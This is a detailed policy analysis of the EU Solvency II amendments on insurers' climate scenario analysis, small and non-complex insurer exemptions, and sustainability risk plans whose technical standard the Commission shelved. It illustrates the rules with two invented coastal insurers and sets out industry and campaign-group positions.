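Supervisors lose some influence over small insurers. Under the opinion, they could expect scenario analysis from any insurer with a material climate risk, though simpler businesses could use simpler methods. From 2027, a small and non-complex insurer can decline to do this analysis, and a supervisor needs a specific reason to take the exemption away.

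### Who counts as small and non-complex

The smallest insurers are outside Solvency II, so they have no duties under Article 45a. The amending directive raises the limits for this exclusion to €15 million of annual premiums and €50 million of technical provisions, though other conditions also apply. An excluded insurer can keep its Solvency II licence, and member states can impose similar rules on it under national law.

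Article 29a of Solvency II sets the criteria for small and non-complex insurers. An insurer must meet all the criteria for its type of business in the two financial years before it qualifies.

| Criterion | Life insurers | Non-life insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At most €1 billion of technical provisions for life business | At most €100 million of annual non-life premiums |
| Interest rate risk | Capital requirement for this risk at most 5% of technical provisions | None |
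| Profitability | None | Average combined ratio below 100% over three years |
| Specialised business | None | At most 30% of non-life premiums from aircraft, ships, goods in transit, credit and suretyship |
| Business in other member states | Below either €20 million or 10% of annual premiums | Same |
| Investment risk | Capital requirements for market risk and some related risks at most 20% of investments | Same |
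| Reinsurance accepted from others | At most 50% of annual premiums | Same |
| Solvency Capital Requirement | Met | Same |

The combined ratio is claims and expenses as a share of premiums, so a figure below 100% means the insurer makes a profit on its policies before investment income. For this test, insurers calculate it after reinsurance. A company that sells both life and non-life insurance uses the life column if life business makes up at least 20% of its technical provisions, and the non-life column if non-life business brings in at least 40% of its premiums. If both conditions apply, it must meet the criteria in both columns.

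Some companies can never qualify, including insurers that calculate their capital requirement with an approved internal model and the parent companies of most insurance groups and financial conglomerates. Insurers that manage group pension funds with more than €1 billion of assets cannot qualify either.

None of the criteria measures exposure to climate change. A company that insures only houses on a vulnerable coast can qualify if it is small, profitable and adequately capitalised. Its size limits the damage its failure could do to the financial system, but its customers may be more exposed than those of a large insurer with policies across Europe. EIOPA expected central functions such as risk management to cost small insurers relatively more, but noted that a business concentrated in a few local markets can be simpler to analyse. The coastal insurer could perhaps use a single regional flood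 study, which weakens the case for exempting it. EIOPA must report by 31 January 2030 on how the criteria affect policyholders, financial stability and fair competition.

### How an insurer obtains and loses the exemption

An insurer that meets the criteria notifies its national supervisor, providing evidence, a declaration that it plans no strategic change that would make it fail the criteria within three years, and a list of the reliefs it expects to use. The supervisor has two months to object, and can do so only if the insurer fails the criteria, would fall short of its capital requirement without certain transitional reliefs, or has more than 5% of the national life or non-life market. In a country with a non-life market of €700 million, an insurer with premiums of €40 million would exceed that share.

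If the supervisor does not respond in time, the insurer qualifies automatically. For notifications in the first six months after 30 January 2027, the supervisor has four months instead of two. A notification made in mid-August 2027 could therefore take effect in mid-October, before one made in mid-July.

Qualifying insurers can use every relief the directive offers small and non-complex companies, including the Article 45a(5) exemption from climate scenarios. They can also conduct an ORSA every two years instead of every year, unless the supervisor decides their circumstances require more frequent assessments. They must still monitor their risks continuously and carry out a new ORSA without delay after a significant change in their risk profile.

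The supervisor can ask an insurer to stop using one or more of the reliefs if it has serious concerns about the insurer's risk profile, and must justify the request in writing. Article 29c recognises a serious concern in three situations:

- the insurer no longer meets its capital requirement, or may fail to do so within three months
- its system of governance is ineffective
- its risk profile has changed so much that it could significantly breach the criteria for small and non-complex insurers

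High exposure to climate change is not on this list. A supervisor worried about the coastal insurer would probably have to argue that its governance is ineffective, perhaps because the insurer ignored published flood maps in its materiality assessment. If the insurer does the assessment competently and finds a serious exposure, the supervisor has no obvious ground for demanding scenarios.

An insurer that stops meeting the criteria must inform the supervisor without delay. It loses its status only if the breach continues for two consecutive years, and the loss takes effect from the following financial year. If it starts using an internal model or falls under another exclusion, it loses the status from the next financial year, without the two-year wait.

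### Insurers with special approval, captives and groups

Article 29d allows insurers that do not qualify as small and non-complex to ask their supervisor for some of the same reliefs, including the two-year ORSA and freedom from the additional macroeconomic analysis. It does not list the exemption from climate scenarios, although Article 13 includes that exemption in the directive's general definition of such reliefs. A mid-sized insurer therefore cannot obtain that exemption through approval, however simple its business.

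With a two-year ORSA, such an insurer may even have to run its scenario analysis more often. An insurer with an annual ORSA can include the analysis in every third one. If an insurer with a two-year ORSA left the analysis out of one, four years would pass between analyses, which exceeds the limit in Article 45a. That insurer would have to include the analysis every time or carry out an extra assessment.

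Captives, which are insurers that a company or group owns to cover its own risks, have an easier route to the status of small and non-complex insurer. A captive of any size can qualify if it sells no compulsory third-party liability insurance and insures only companies in its group, or people eligible for cover under the group's policies who account for less than 5% of technical provisions. The exclusions, such as the one for internal models, still apply. A qualifying captive does not have to run scenarios but must still assess materiality. A captive that cannot qualify must meet all the duties in Article 45a, though it may still be allowed to carry out its ORSA every two years. Many captives will publish no climate statement, because Article 51 limits their public report to quantitative data.

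Article 246 also applies the governance rules, including Article 45a, to insurance groups, so the parent must assess the group's climate exposure and, if it is material, run scenarios for the group. Each subsidiary has the same duties for its own business. A subsidiary covered by a group sustainability risk plan does not have to draw up its own, but there is no equivalent exemption for scenarios. If the group supervisor agrees, an older rule lets a group reduce the work by conducting its own ORSA and those of its subsidiaries together, in a single document, though each subsidiary must still meet the requirements.

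Article 213a also creates a category of small and non-complex groups, which do not have to run scenarios at group level. The criteria are similar to those for single insurers. A small subsidiary of a large group can itself be exempt. The group's scenarios should still take the subsidiary's business into account, because the group ORSA must cover all the group's insurance activities, but the subsidiary's national supervisor may learn little about the subsidiary from them.

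### Two invented insurers

Estuary and Dune are invented insurers that both cover homes and small businesses against fire, storm and flood in the same coastal member state. Estuary has annual premiums of €450 million. Dune has €40 million, all from its home country, and meets every criterion for a small and non-complex insurer. Both use the standard formula, end their financial year on 31 December and belong to no group. Each completed its last ORSA under the old rules on 30 November 2026.

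Estuary is far above the €100 million limit, so it must apply Article 45a in full. Its next ORSA is due by 30 November 2027. Estuary compares the addresses of insured buildings with official flood maps and finds that a third of the insured value is in areas where flooding will become more frequent by 2050. The exposure is material because the board would want to know this before deciding where to sell policies.

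In the same ORSA, Estuary specifies two scenarios to 2060. In the cooler one, warming stays at 1.5°C, but a sudden carbon tax in 2030 cuts the value of Estuary's €60 million of investments in carbon-intensive companies by a fifth, or €12 million. In the hotter one, warming is on course for more than 3°C by 2100. For flood claims, Estuary uses the 38% rise in flood losses that EIOPA found in a real insurer's ORSA, which was based on a pathway of very high emissions.

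Estuary pays €40 million a year in flood claims. A 38% increase would add €15.2 million, or about 3.4% of its premiums. If claims and costs now take up 96% of premiums, the increase would bring them to 99.4%. If its reinsurers also charged €15 million more, the total would reach 102.7% and Estuary would lose money on its policies. This simple calculation holds premiums constant. Estuary could raise them, so the next step would be to estimate how many customers would leave and whether competitors would face the same costs.

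The directive gives no date for the first such analysis. Three readings are possible:

- **In the first ORSA under the new rules.** Estuary's analysis would be due by 30 November 2027. This is the safest choice, since the insurer has to specify its scenarios then anyway.
- **Within three years of the date of application.** The limit would be 30 January 2030. Because the analysis has to be part of an ORSA, Estuary would include it in the one due by 30 November 2029.
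- **Within three years of the first ORSA under the new rules.** The limit would be 30 November 2030. This reading is hard to defend, because Estuary could then go almost four years under a three-year rule without an analysis.

Dune notifies its supervisor on 30 January 2027. If the supervisor raises no objection, Dune qualifies by 30 May 2027 and can move to an ORSA every two years. Its materiality assessment is therefore due a year after Estuary's. Dune may well find it is more exposed than Estuary, but it can record this without calculating what 3°C of warming would do to its business. For the assessment, Dune could follow the case studies in EIOPA's application guidance.

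The table gives the latest date for each step, using the second of the three readings for the scenario analysis.

| Step | Estuary | Dune |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes small and non-complex | Cannot qualify | 30 May 2027 |
| First materiality assessment | 30 November 2027 | 30 November 2028 |
| Two scenarios specified | 30 November 2027 | Not required |
| First analysis of their effects | 30 January 2030, so in the ORSA due by 30 November 2029 | Not required |
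| First review of the scenarios | 30 November 2030 | Not required |
| First public statement on climate exposure | 5 May 2028 | 6 May 2030 |

In the last row, we assume that the statement first appears in reports on the 2027 financial year. Insurers have 18 weeks after the end of the year to publish them. Reports on 2026 are due in May 2027, after the new rules begin to apply, but many insurers will not yet have completed an Article 45a materiality assessment by then. In two years out of three, Dune may limit what it publishes for market professionals to quantitative data, so its first full report may be the one on 2029. It must still give policyholders a brief description of its sustainability risks every year.

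A significant change in either company's risk profile would bring its next ORSA forward. A severe storm could also end Dune's exemption. Suppose its combined ratio is 94% in 2026, 95% in 2027, 125% in the storm year of 2028 and 95% in 2029. The three-year average is about 105% in both 2028 and 2029, above the 100% limit for two consecutive years. Dune loses its status from 2030, two years after the storm, and must specify two climate scenarios in its next ORSA.

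## Sustainability risk plans and the technical standards that were shelved

Dune is exempt only from the climate scenarios. It must still draw up a sustainability risk plan, because the amended Article 44 requires one from both small and large insurers. Lawmakers left most of the plan's details to a technical standard, but the Commission shelved that standard in October 2025, so the duty will begin on 30 January 2027 without it.

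### What Article 44 requires

Sustainability risks are environmental, social and governance developments that could cost an insurer money, such as floods or lawsuits over working conditions. Under Article 44(2b), as published on EUR-Lex, insurers must develop plans for these risks and monitor how they carry out those plans. Each plan must include quantifiable targets, and processes for monitoring and addressing the financial risks over the short, medium and long term. It must cover risks from EU and national policy, in particular the European Climate Law. Insurers must also consider the latest reports of the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change.

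The plan concerns the insurer's own finances, so an insurer could meet a target for flood losses by cancelling its policies on a flood plain and leaving the homeowners without cover.

Some insurers also publish a sustainability report under Directive 2013/34/EU, the EU's accounting directive, which includes their plans for making their business compatible with 1.5°C of warming and with climate neutrality by 2050. Article 44(2b) requires the actions in the risk plan and, where relevant, its methods and assumptions to be consistent with these published plans. For example, an insurer that announces it will sell its coal investments by 2030 cannot assume in its risk plan that it will hold them until 2040.

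Under paragraph 2d, insurers must publish their quantifiable targets every year. Paragraph 2e exempts a subsidiary if its EU parent has to draw up a group plan that covers it. The only relief for other insurers is that the targets, processes and actions must be proportionate to the sustainability risks of their business.

Paragraph 2c gave EIOPA until 29 January 2026 to send the Commission draft technical standards. The standards were to specify how insurers should identify and measure sustainability risks, what the plans should contain, how supervisors should treat them, and which parts insurers should publish.

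### What EIOPA's draft would have required

EIOPA published its draft on 4 December 2024, five weeks before the directive appeared in the EU's official journal. It worked from the text that Parliament had approved in April. In EIOPA's *Regulatory Technical Standards on management of sustainability risks including sustainability risk plans* (2024), the plan has six minimum elements:

1. governance arrangements and policies for material sustainability risks
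2. a risk assessment, made up of a materiality assessment and a financial risk assessment
3. an explanation of the main results
4. risk metrics, where relevant, for different scenarios and time horizons
5. quantifiable targets for the short, medium and long term
6. the actions by which the insurer will meet the targets

The board would first have set limits on the sustainability risks the insurer was willing to bear. Its members would have needed enough collective knowledge to judge these risks, with training if necessary. The risk management staff would have chosen the methods and recorded the gaps in their data. They could not have relied on past losses alone and, where the risks were serious enough, would have had to use stress tests or scenarios. The actuaries would have considered whether the insurer could still price certain hazards and afford reinsurance for them.

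EIOPA also observed that bonuses in the industry mostly reward results over one year, or over three to five years, which is short for a risk that may take decades to develop. An insurer that rewarded managers for a vague aim such as "improving sustainability" would have to set specific goals that an auditor could check.

The materiality assessment would cover every kind of sustainability risk, not only climate change. It would include the insurer's own effects on the environment and society where these could create a financial risk for the insurer, for example by damaging its reputation. EIOPA proposed no common threshold for materiality. Each insurer would define and document its own numerical threshold and explain why it considered some risks immaterial.

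The insurer would then carry out a financial risk assessment of the material risks in its ORSA, using the two scenarios of Article 45a for climate change. It would use the results to set its targets, and would report the plan to its supervisor on a timetable aligned with its regular reports.

Suppose Estuary treats any risk that could cost more than 2% of its annual premiums as material. The extra flood claims in its hotter scenario come to €15.2 million a year, or about 3.4% of its €450 million of premiums, so flooding is material. Estuary might then aim to limit the increase to 2% of premiums, or €9 million a year, by 2040. It would have to avoid €6.2 million of claims a year, perhaps by offering discounts to customers who install flood barriers and by writing fewer new policies on the flood plain.

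EIOPA maintained that the draft required only what insurers were already expected to do. This is mostly right for governance. Since August 2022 the Solvency II delegated regulation has required insurers to include sustainability risks in their underwriting and investment policies, in the actuaries' opinion on underwriting and in their pay policy. The claim is less convincing for social risks and biodiversity loss, since EIOPA acknowledged that insurers were further ahead in measuring climate risks. The draft would also have required insurers to define materiality in figures, which the text of Article 45a does not.

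The draft standard would have let small and non-complex insurers use simpler methods for the financial risk assessment and make fewer disclosures. Dune lost these reliefs when the standard was shelved. It can still argue to its supervisor that a short plan is proportionate to its business, but it has no rule to cite.

### The Commission's list of 115 measures

The consultation closed on 26 February 2025. EIOPA had promised to revise its proposal afterwards and publish a report responding to the comments. On 1 October the Commission told EIOPA and three other EU financial authorities by letter that it would not adopt a number of "non-essential" Level 2 acts before 1 October 2027.

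The list attached to the letter, which the EU's securities markets authority ESMA also published, has 115 entries, 25 of which concern Solvency II. Some of these are old powers that the Commission may never have needed, but item 37, the standard on sustainability risk management, came from a directive that had been in force for only eight months. The Commission had expected to adopt that standard in the second quarter of 2026. The list also includes sector-specific sustainability reporting standards, which might also have given insurers more detail.

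The European Commission (2025) gave its reasons in a letter, *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation*. During the previous legislative term, Parliament and the Council had empowered it to adopt around 430 Level 2 measures. The Commission argued that so many rules can raise companies' costs and make the law harder to follow, and that Parliament and the Council need considerable resources to scrutinise them. It had consulted both institutions before writing the letter.

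This is a reasonable argument about volume, but it fits item 37 poorly. Shelving a standard saves insurers the most work when the duty behind it is also dropped. Here the duty to draw up a plan remains, and each insurer has to decide for itself what counts as a plan. A large group with its own sustainability department may welcome that freedom, but a company like Dune might have preferred a template.

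The letter did not change the directive, so EIOPA's deadline of 29 January 2026 remained in law and passed without a submission. EIOPA's *Q&A 3553* (2026), a reply to a question from April, lists seven new technical standards from the Solvency II review. EIOPA had published final reports on four, including one that specifies which insurers must carry out the deeper macroeconomic analysis in the ORSA. It had published none on the other three, including the one on sustainability risk management, because the Commission had deprioritised them.

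In August 2026, someone asked EIOPA where to find the overdue standard on sustainability risks. EIOPA's *Q&A 3630* (2026) refers to the earlier answer and repeats that no final report exists.

Even if the Commission took up the standard again on 1 October 2027, the plans would already have been compulsory for eight months, and EIOPA would still have to finish its draft.

### Banks received their guidelines

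EU lawmakers gave the European Banking Authority (EBA), EIOPA's counterpart for banks, an almost identical task, but asked for guidelines instead of a technical standard. According to a Bundestag document, the EBA published the guidelines in January 2025, and they cover the plans that banks must draw up for these risks.

Lawmakers presumably chose a technical standard for insurers because it is binding, but such a standard needs the Commission's approval. The insurance standard was still a draft when the Commission changed its priorities, while the weaker banking instrument had been finished for almost nine months.

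Germany has since written the banks' duty into national law. *Umgang deutscher Banken mit Klimarisiken und Rolle der Aufsicht* (Beck, Lucks and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the Greens, describes how the new law makes risk plans a compulsory part of a bank's risk strategy. The German supervisor, BaFin, can order a bank to revise its plan or run a stress test. Small and medium-sized banks get some relief, such as longer deadlines or permission to describe their targets in words alone. Article 44(2b) gives insurers no such permission, and their targets must be quantifiable.

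The Greens asked how these reliefs fit with the fact that small banks often lend mostly in one region, a difficulty that Dune also presents among insurers. They also cited a BaFin survey in which only 10% of banks saw a material effect of physical climate risks on their main risk categories, and took this as proof that banks underestimate the danger. Some banks may have little exposure, so the figure alone does not prove that. It does suggest that many plans will be thin if companies judge materiality for themselves.

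### The first Omnibus

On the day EIOPA's consultation closed, the Commission proposed the first of several "Omnibus" laws, each of which amends a group of existing laws to simplify them. The European Parliament and Council adopted it in February 2026. Their *Directive amending Directives 2006/43/EC, 2013/34/EU, (EU) 2022/2464 and (EU) 2024/1760* (2026) changes the rules on corporate sustainability reporting and on due diligence, the duty of large companies to look for environmental and human rights harm in their supply chains.

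The reporting duty was due to cover large companies in general, but since the Omnibus it applies only to those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million of annual turnover. Estuary's premiums are exactly €450 million, so it would just miss the second test. The Omnibus also removed the due diligence rule that required the very largest companies to adopt a climate transition plan.

EIOPA had designed its draft around both sets of rules so that an insurer could prepare its material once and use it for both its supervisor and its public report. This would have limited the extra cost of the risk plan. Many insurers will now have no public report, so they would prepare the material only for their supervisor.

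The Omnibus did not change the risk plans, since Solvency II is not among the four directives it amends. The consistency requirement in Article 44(2b) applies only where an insurer reports under the accounting directive. An insurer that no longer has to report, and does not do so voluntarily, is exempt from that requirement but still needs a risk plan. Oddly, lawmakers relieved many mid-sized insurers of the broader public report but left them with a narrower plan whose contents nobody has specified.

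### Why Article 45a works without a standard

Article 45a gives neither EIOPA nor the Commission a mandate to add detail, so insurers can apply it as it stands. In December 2025, The European Actuary contrasted this with the management of sustainability risks, which it described as not yet concrete.

The duty to draw up a plan under Article 44(2b) is also not formally conditional on the technical standard, so an insurer cannot refuse to draw one up because the standard is missing. The difference is in how much an insurer can learn from the directive alone.

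| Subject | What the directive itself requires | What the standard was to add |
|---|---|---|
| Climate scenarios (Article 45a) | At least two, on either side of 2°C, with an analysis at least every three years | Nothing |
| Contents of the plan | Quantifiable targets, and processes to monitor and address the risks | The full list of elements, with timelines, intermediate targets and milestones |
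| Methods | Systems for identifying, measuring, managing and monitoring sustainability risks | Minimum standards and reference methods |
| Link with the scenarios | None stated in Article 44(2b) | How the plan relates to the ORSA and Article 45a |
| Supervision | Supervisors ensure that insurers have suitable strategies, policies, processes and systems | How supervisors should approach the plans and targets |
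| Publication | The quantifiable targets, every year | Other elements of the plan |

The intermediate targets matter most in practice because without them a supervisor would have little to check for twenty years. The directive mentions them only in EIOPA's mandate, so without the standard an insurer can set a single target for 2050 and no milestones, as long as it also addresses the short and medium term in some way.

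What insurers publish will also vary. Article 51 requires them to include in their annual report on solvency and financial condition whichever elements of the plan the standard selects, and at present there are none. Paragraph 2d still requires insurers to publish their targets. One might publish a limit on flood losses as a share of its premiums and another the carbon footprint of its bonds, so readers could not compare the two.

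The gap also affects supervisors. They can easily act against an insurer that has no plan, just as they can when a climate scenario is missing, but a weak plan is harder to challenge. Suppose Estuary's only target is to review the flood exposure of all its policies every five years. That target is quantifiable, so the supervisor would have to argue that it does not "address" the risk, or that it is disproportionate for a company with a third of its insured value in areas of rising flood risk. Those are good arguments, but supervisors in different countries may well apply them differently, which the standard was meant to prevent.

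### What insurers must have ready on 30 January 2027

No transitional provision in Article 44 postpones the plans, so insurers should have one when the new rules begin to apply. At a minimum, it should contain:

- the insurer's sustainability risks over the short, medium and long term
- at least one quantifiable target for addressing them, and preferably one for each period
- the processes by which the insurer monitors the risks and its progress
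- evidence that it has considered the Scientific Advisory Board's latest reports
- actions and assumptions that match its public sustainability report, if it publishes one under the accounting directive

Estuary needs a plan by 30 January 2027, ten months before its first ORSA under the new rules is due, and it might not analyse its climate scenarios until 2029. It will therefore have to set its first targets using the flood maps and investment data it already has, and revise those targets once it has scenario results. Dune must also quantify its targets, but it will never have scenario results unless it runs scenarios voluntarily.

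Insurers can use EIOPA's draft as a checklist. It has no legal force, and EIOPA never answered the objections to it in a final report, but it is still the most detailed account of what EIOPA thought a plan should contain. Insurers also have to follow the sustainability provisions of the delegated regulation, which apply even without the technical standard.

Paragraph 2d does not set a date by which insurers must first publish their targets. Most insurers will probably include them in the annual report on solvency and financial condition. Read literally, paragraph 2d requires small and non-complex insurers to publish their targets even in the years when they may shorten that report.

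### The position in December 2026

Germany is transposing the amending directive in the same bill as a second directive, which covers insurers that fail or are close to failing. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, commented on the bill on 12 June 2026. Of the five requests in the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinien (EU) 2025/1 und (EU) 2025/2* (2026), four concern recovery plans and the fund that would pay for winding up failed insurers, and none concerns sustainability risk plans.

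In the fifth request, the Bundesrat asked the federal government to use all the freedom in the directive to relieve small and non-complex insurers. Its example was the external audit of their solvency reports. The directive exempts these insurers but lets member states require the audit anyway, which the government wanted to do because it considered the potential risk high. The Bundesrat feared that German insurers would fall behind competitors from countries with lighter rules. A company like Dune may therefore face different costs in different member states under the same directive.

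The Bundestag voted on the bill on 25 September 2026 after a half-hour debate (Hausding, 2026, *Tankrabatt sowie Sanierung und Abwicklung von Versicherungsunternehmen*).

Other implementing measures have moved faster than the sustainability standard. According to Mondaq's *Insurance quarterly legal and regulatory update*, the Commission consulted on changes to the Solvency II delegated regulation in July 2025. It made them in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269. EIOPA completed revised templates for supervisory reporting and public disclosure in March 2026. Neither measure can replace the shelved standard, which has its own legal basis in Article 44(2c) and needs a draft from EIOPA.

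The European Commission has also announced that it will propose to amend or repeal the mandates on its list that have legal deadlines when it next revises the laws that contain them. For Article 44, it could propose removing only paragraph 2c, which would make the present situation permanent, with insurers owing their supervisors a plan that no EU standard describes. Or it could propose removing the plans as well, leaving Article 45a as the main new climate duty for insurers. Either change would need the agreement of the Council and of Parliament, which added the plans to the directive.

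## Views on how far the duty should be written into law

Insurers' associations want the EU to delete the sustainability risk plans, while campaign groups want to keep them and add stricter duties. The climate scenarios in Article 45a are less controversial. In January 2021 Europe's mutual insurers argued that the costs of long-term scenarios outweighed the benefits, but by December 2022 the industry's main European association supported a legal duty to run them.

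### The case for binding plans

ShareAction, in *Sustainability in SolvencyII trilogues*, argued that a legal duty to draw up transition plans would push insurers to take sustainability risks seriously. The short-term bonuses that EIOPA later criticised support this argument, because a manager rewarded for short-term results can postpone the work without breaking any rule if it appears only in guidance.

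The German insurers' association, GDV, thinks insurers need no such push. In *Avoid new double regulation*, GDV argued that insurers already have sophisticated risk management because they bear the consequences of their decisions with their own funds. This argument is good for losses in the next few years but weaker for losses in 2050, when today's managers will have left and some of the cost may fall on homeowners who can no longer find insurance.

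Binding rules would also treat insurers in different countries more equally. BETTER FINANCE (2025), a European federation of investors and users of financial services, argued that consistent baseline climate scenarios help insurers compete on equal terms and make their assessments easier to compare. An EIOPA opinion cannot guarantee this consistency, since national supervisors are free to ignore it. The directive sets a common minimum but lets each insurer choose its own two scenarios. Comparable results would therefore require binding rules on which scenarios to use, as well as a binding duty to analyse them.

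Supervisors also need a duty they can enforce. In *Transition Planning for Insurers* (2024), Finance Watch, a Brussels group that campaigns on financial regulation, recommended making transition planning part of the regular supervisory review. Supervisors would then look beyond the usual time frames and treat limiting climate damage as a way to protect financial stability.

These groups see the adopted plans as only a start. ShareAction called the version that Parliament's committee adopted in July 2023 "a small step forward", but it was more critical of the deal negotiators reached that November. In *EU negotiations on Solvency II fail to make transition plans mandatory*, it objected that the plans would cover only the risks to insurers and not the damage insurers do, for example by financing fossil fuels. It had wanted clear targets for cutting emissions.

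Views differ on what insurance supervision is for. Suppose Estuary, the larger of the two invented insurers, owns bonds of a coal company that mature in 2028. A carbon tax in 2030 would cost it nothing on those bonds, so a plan about its own financial risks could omit them. A plan with emissions targets would include them, because Estuary is financing coal now. Under "double materiality", a company considers both how sustainability issues affect it and how it affects the environment and society. GDV, in *Consultation on the proposal for RTS on management of sustainability risks* (2025), maintained that an insurer's own impact belongs in a Solvency II plan only where it creates a financial risk for that insurer. GDV's position is closer than double materiality to the wording of Article 44, which concerns financial risks, and to the purpose of rules that protect policyholders.

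In *Better Green Than Sorry*, written for the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, Mack (2025) argued for going further because climate losses can spread from individual insurers to the wider financial system and economy. He argued that supervisors need rules for this from the start. For example, an insurer could protect itself by leaving a flood-prone region, but the region's mortgage lenders would then hold loans on uninsured houses. This argument does not depend on insurers having a duty to the climate. Mack proposed including double materiality in the plans and climate risk in capital requirements.

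ShareAction wanted "one for one" capital requirements for new fossil fuel projects, meaning an insurer would hold a euro of its own funds for every euro it invested. Insurance Europe opposed any change to capital requirements without evidence of a difference in risk, but it supported regular updates of the standard formula's parameters for natural catastrophes, which the directive now requires. The remaining dispute over capital is therefore mostly about investments. It is hard to settle with past data because the losses that campaigners expect on fossil fuel assets depend on policies that governments have not yet adopted.

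### The case for scenarios without plans

*Simplification with impact*, a position paper that appeared in the German Bundestag's lobby register in December 2025, briefly makes the case against the plans. It names no author, but it presents the concerns of German insurers and repeats GDV's demand to delete the plans. It argues that an extra plan adds nothing because the ORSA already covers sustainability risks and long-term climate scenarios are mandatory. According to the paper, the Commission acknowledged the problem when it shelved the technical standard, but only deleting the duty itself would give insurers legal certainty.

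The point about certainty is a good one, but the EU could also provide certainty by finishing the standard.

GDV expanded on its argument about duplication in its comments on EIOPA's draft standard, calling the plans superfluous where existing rules already cover their content and a source of substantial, unnecessary cost where they go further. But one could say the same of the scenario duty in Article 45a, since Solvency II already required insurers to assess long-term risks. GDV nevertheless accepts climate scenarios and described the analysis of climate risk as "well established and sensible". It therefore accepts that a specific duty can be worth its cost even when a general one exists, and would have to show why this is not true of the plans.

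GDV's complaint about duplication was partly about paperwork. It asked whether the financial risk assessment in the ORSA would have to be repeated in the plan. Cross-references could solve this. In *RTS sustainability risk plan* (2025), the Actuarial Association of Europe suggested letting insurers refer to the plan in the ORSA, and EIOPA wrote that it aimed to limit the burden by building the plans into insurers' existing risk management.

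The plans may also overlap with the climate transition plans that some companies publish under EU reporting rules. In July 2024, however, Insurance Europe said the two were different because only the risk plan deals with financial risks to the insurer. It wanted them clearly separated in law but expected them to be consistent anyway, because a company has only one view of how climate change will affect its strategy. That earlier position makes it harder for the industry to object to overlap. Staff may still have to gather the same data for both plans, but that is a reason to let them reuse it.

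*Simplification with impact* adds that the risk plans would cancel the relief for insurers that the first Omnibus exempted from publishing a sustainability report. This is an argument about cost rather than duplication, because an insurer that has stopped publishing a transition plan has nothing for the risk plan to duplicate. The paper doesn't estimate that cost either, so a reader cannot compare it with the benefit.

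Insurance Europe's position changed between 2022 and 2025. In December 2022 it supported transition plans for every industry, but considered that putting them into Solvency II as well would be duplication. In July 2024, after Parliament had approved the directive, it accepted the risk plans and asked for as much freedom as possible in drawing them up. In *Solvency II* (2025), published in March, it argued that the existing rules already ensured effective management of sustainability risks and that duplicate requirements would add cost without clear benefits. Later that year, in *Simplification for a more competitive insurance sector*, it asked the EU to delete the plans, or at least to postpone the technical standard until the various frameworks fitted together.

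The Commission had since set a target of cutting the regulatory burden on companies by 25%, so deletion had become a realistic request. Insurance Europe was more cautious again in *Insurers call on EU leaders to deliver a genuine simplification package* (2026). It asked for "targeted adjustments" to the rules on governance and reporting that would not undo the agreement on the Solvency II review, and its public summary did not name the plans.

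The argument that mandatory scenarios are already enough also depends on which insurers have to run them. *Simplification with impact* estimates that around 40 German insurers could qualify as small and non-complex, about 15% of the total by number but less than 1% by assets. It proposes raising the size limits to €500 million of annual premiums for non-life insurers and €3 billion of technical provisions for life insurers. If it met the other criteria, Estuary, which has premiums of €450 million, would then qualify and no longer have to run scenarios. The paper also proposes applying Solvency II only above limits such as €100 million of premiums and €500 million of technical provisions. Dune, the small coastal insurer, has premiums of €40 million and would probably fall outside the directive.

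The paper proposes these changes to reduce administrative work in general, not to avoid climate analysis. But its case for deleting the plans relies on a scenario duty that it would remove from many more insurers.

### Did supervisors call the plans unnecessary?

*Simplification with impact* also attributes the case against the plans to "the supervisors themselves", who supposedly said they did not need the plans to supervise climate risk properly. The paper gives no source, but the most likely one is a June 2023 remark by EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, which GDV quoted in its own campaign against the plans.

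Hielkema expressed clear reservations about adding plans at that time. She listed the many rules that the EU had recently introduced, including changes to the ORSA and to sustainability reporting, and said, "Let's use the information we have today". She wanted to see what this information would bring and monitor how it worked. She did not say that supervisors would never need plans, and she spoke for EIOPA, not for every national supervisor.

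Some of her colleagues may have felt the same. At a conference in September 2023, an unnamed regulator said that work on transition plans should consider the information supervisors already had, according to the summary in Eurofi's *Global and Solvency II insurance frameworks* (2023). A regulator there also contrasted the Commission's wish to reduce bureaucracy with the discussion of transition plans. Neither remark was a claim that the plans are unnecessary.

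EIOPA sounded more favourable in December 2023, once the outcome of the negotiations was becoming clear. In a speech, EIOPA (2023) welcomed the expected changes on climate scenarios, natural catastrophes and the financial risks of the transition as "steps we have been anticipating". A year later it published a detailed draft standard for the plans, but this is only weak evidence that it wanted them, because Parliament and the Council had by then instructed it to write one.

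Hielkema's 2023 argument is also weaker now. She wanted to rely on information from other rules, including the sustainability reporting directive, but the Omnibus has since exempted many companies from reporting under that directive. She welcomed the Omnibus proposal in March 2025 but told a conference that it "leaves us a bit in limbo", as IPE reported.

The German supervisor, BaFin, did not call for deletion either. In BaFin's *Time to simplify* (2025), executive director Rupert Schaefer asked lawmakers to make the requirements for risk plans and transition plans consistent, and to let companies reuse information from one in the other. According to a Bundestag document, BaFin's president did announce that Germany would apply the European guidelines on banks' sustainability risks only in part. That announcement concerned the detail of banking guidelines, not the duty to have a plan, though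 German insurers could cite it as evidence that a supervisor can find such rules excessive. The claim in the lobby paper goes well beyond what Hielkema or BaFin said.

### The case that guidance was enough

The most thorough argument against long-term scenarios came from AMICE, which represents mutual and cooperative insurers in Europe. Its *Consultation on draft supervisory opinion on the use of climate change risk* (2021) responds to EIOPA's draft opinion and predates the Commission's proposal for Article 45a by eight months. AMICE was objecting to a non-binding expectation, and its objections apply even more strongly to a law.

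AMICE argued that climate change is gradual and that insurers can adapt to it as it happens by changing their premiums, reinsurance and investments. Property insurers already update their prices from recent claims, so the effects of climate change enter their calculations without a separate exercise. AMICE saw no evidence that the industry, which had adapted to new technology, wars and the collapse of communism, would be unable to cope with climate change.

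Estuary's figures make this more persuasive. In its hotter scenario, annual flood claims rise by €15.2 million. If the increase builds up evenly from 2027 to 2060, Estuary needs about €460,000 more each year than the year before. That is 0.1% of its present premiums, a rise most customers would hardly notice.

The calculation works less well if the costs come suddenly or fall on a few customers. Estuary's reinsurers might add €15 million to their prices at a single renewal after one bad season. If customers in the areas at risk now pay a third of Estuary's premiums, and it passed both increases on to them, their bills would rise by about 20%. Some would leave or go without insurance. AMICE made an exception for a "global cascade of tipping points", in which the climate changes abruptly. A scenario is most useful for such cases because recent claims cannot show a change that has not started.

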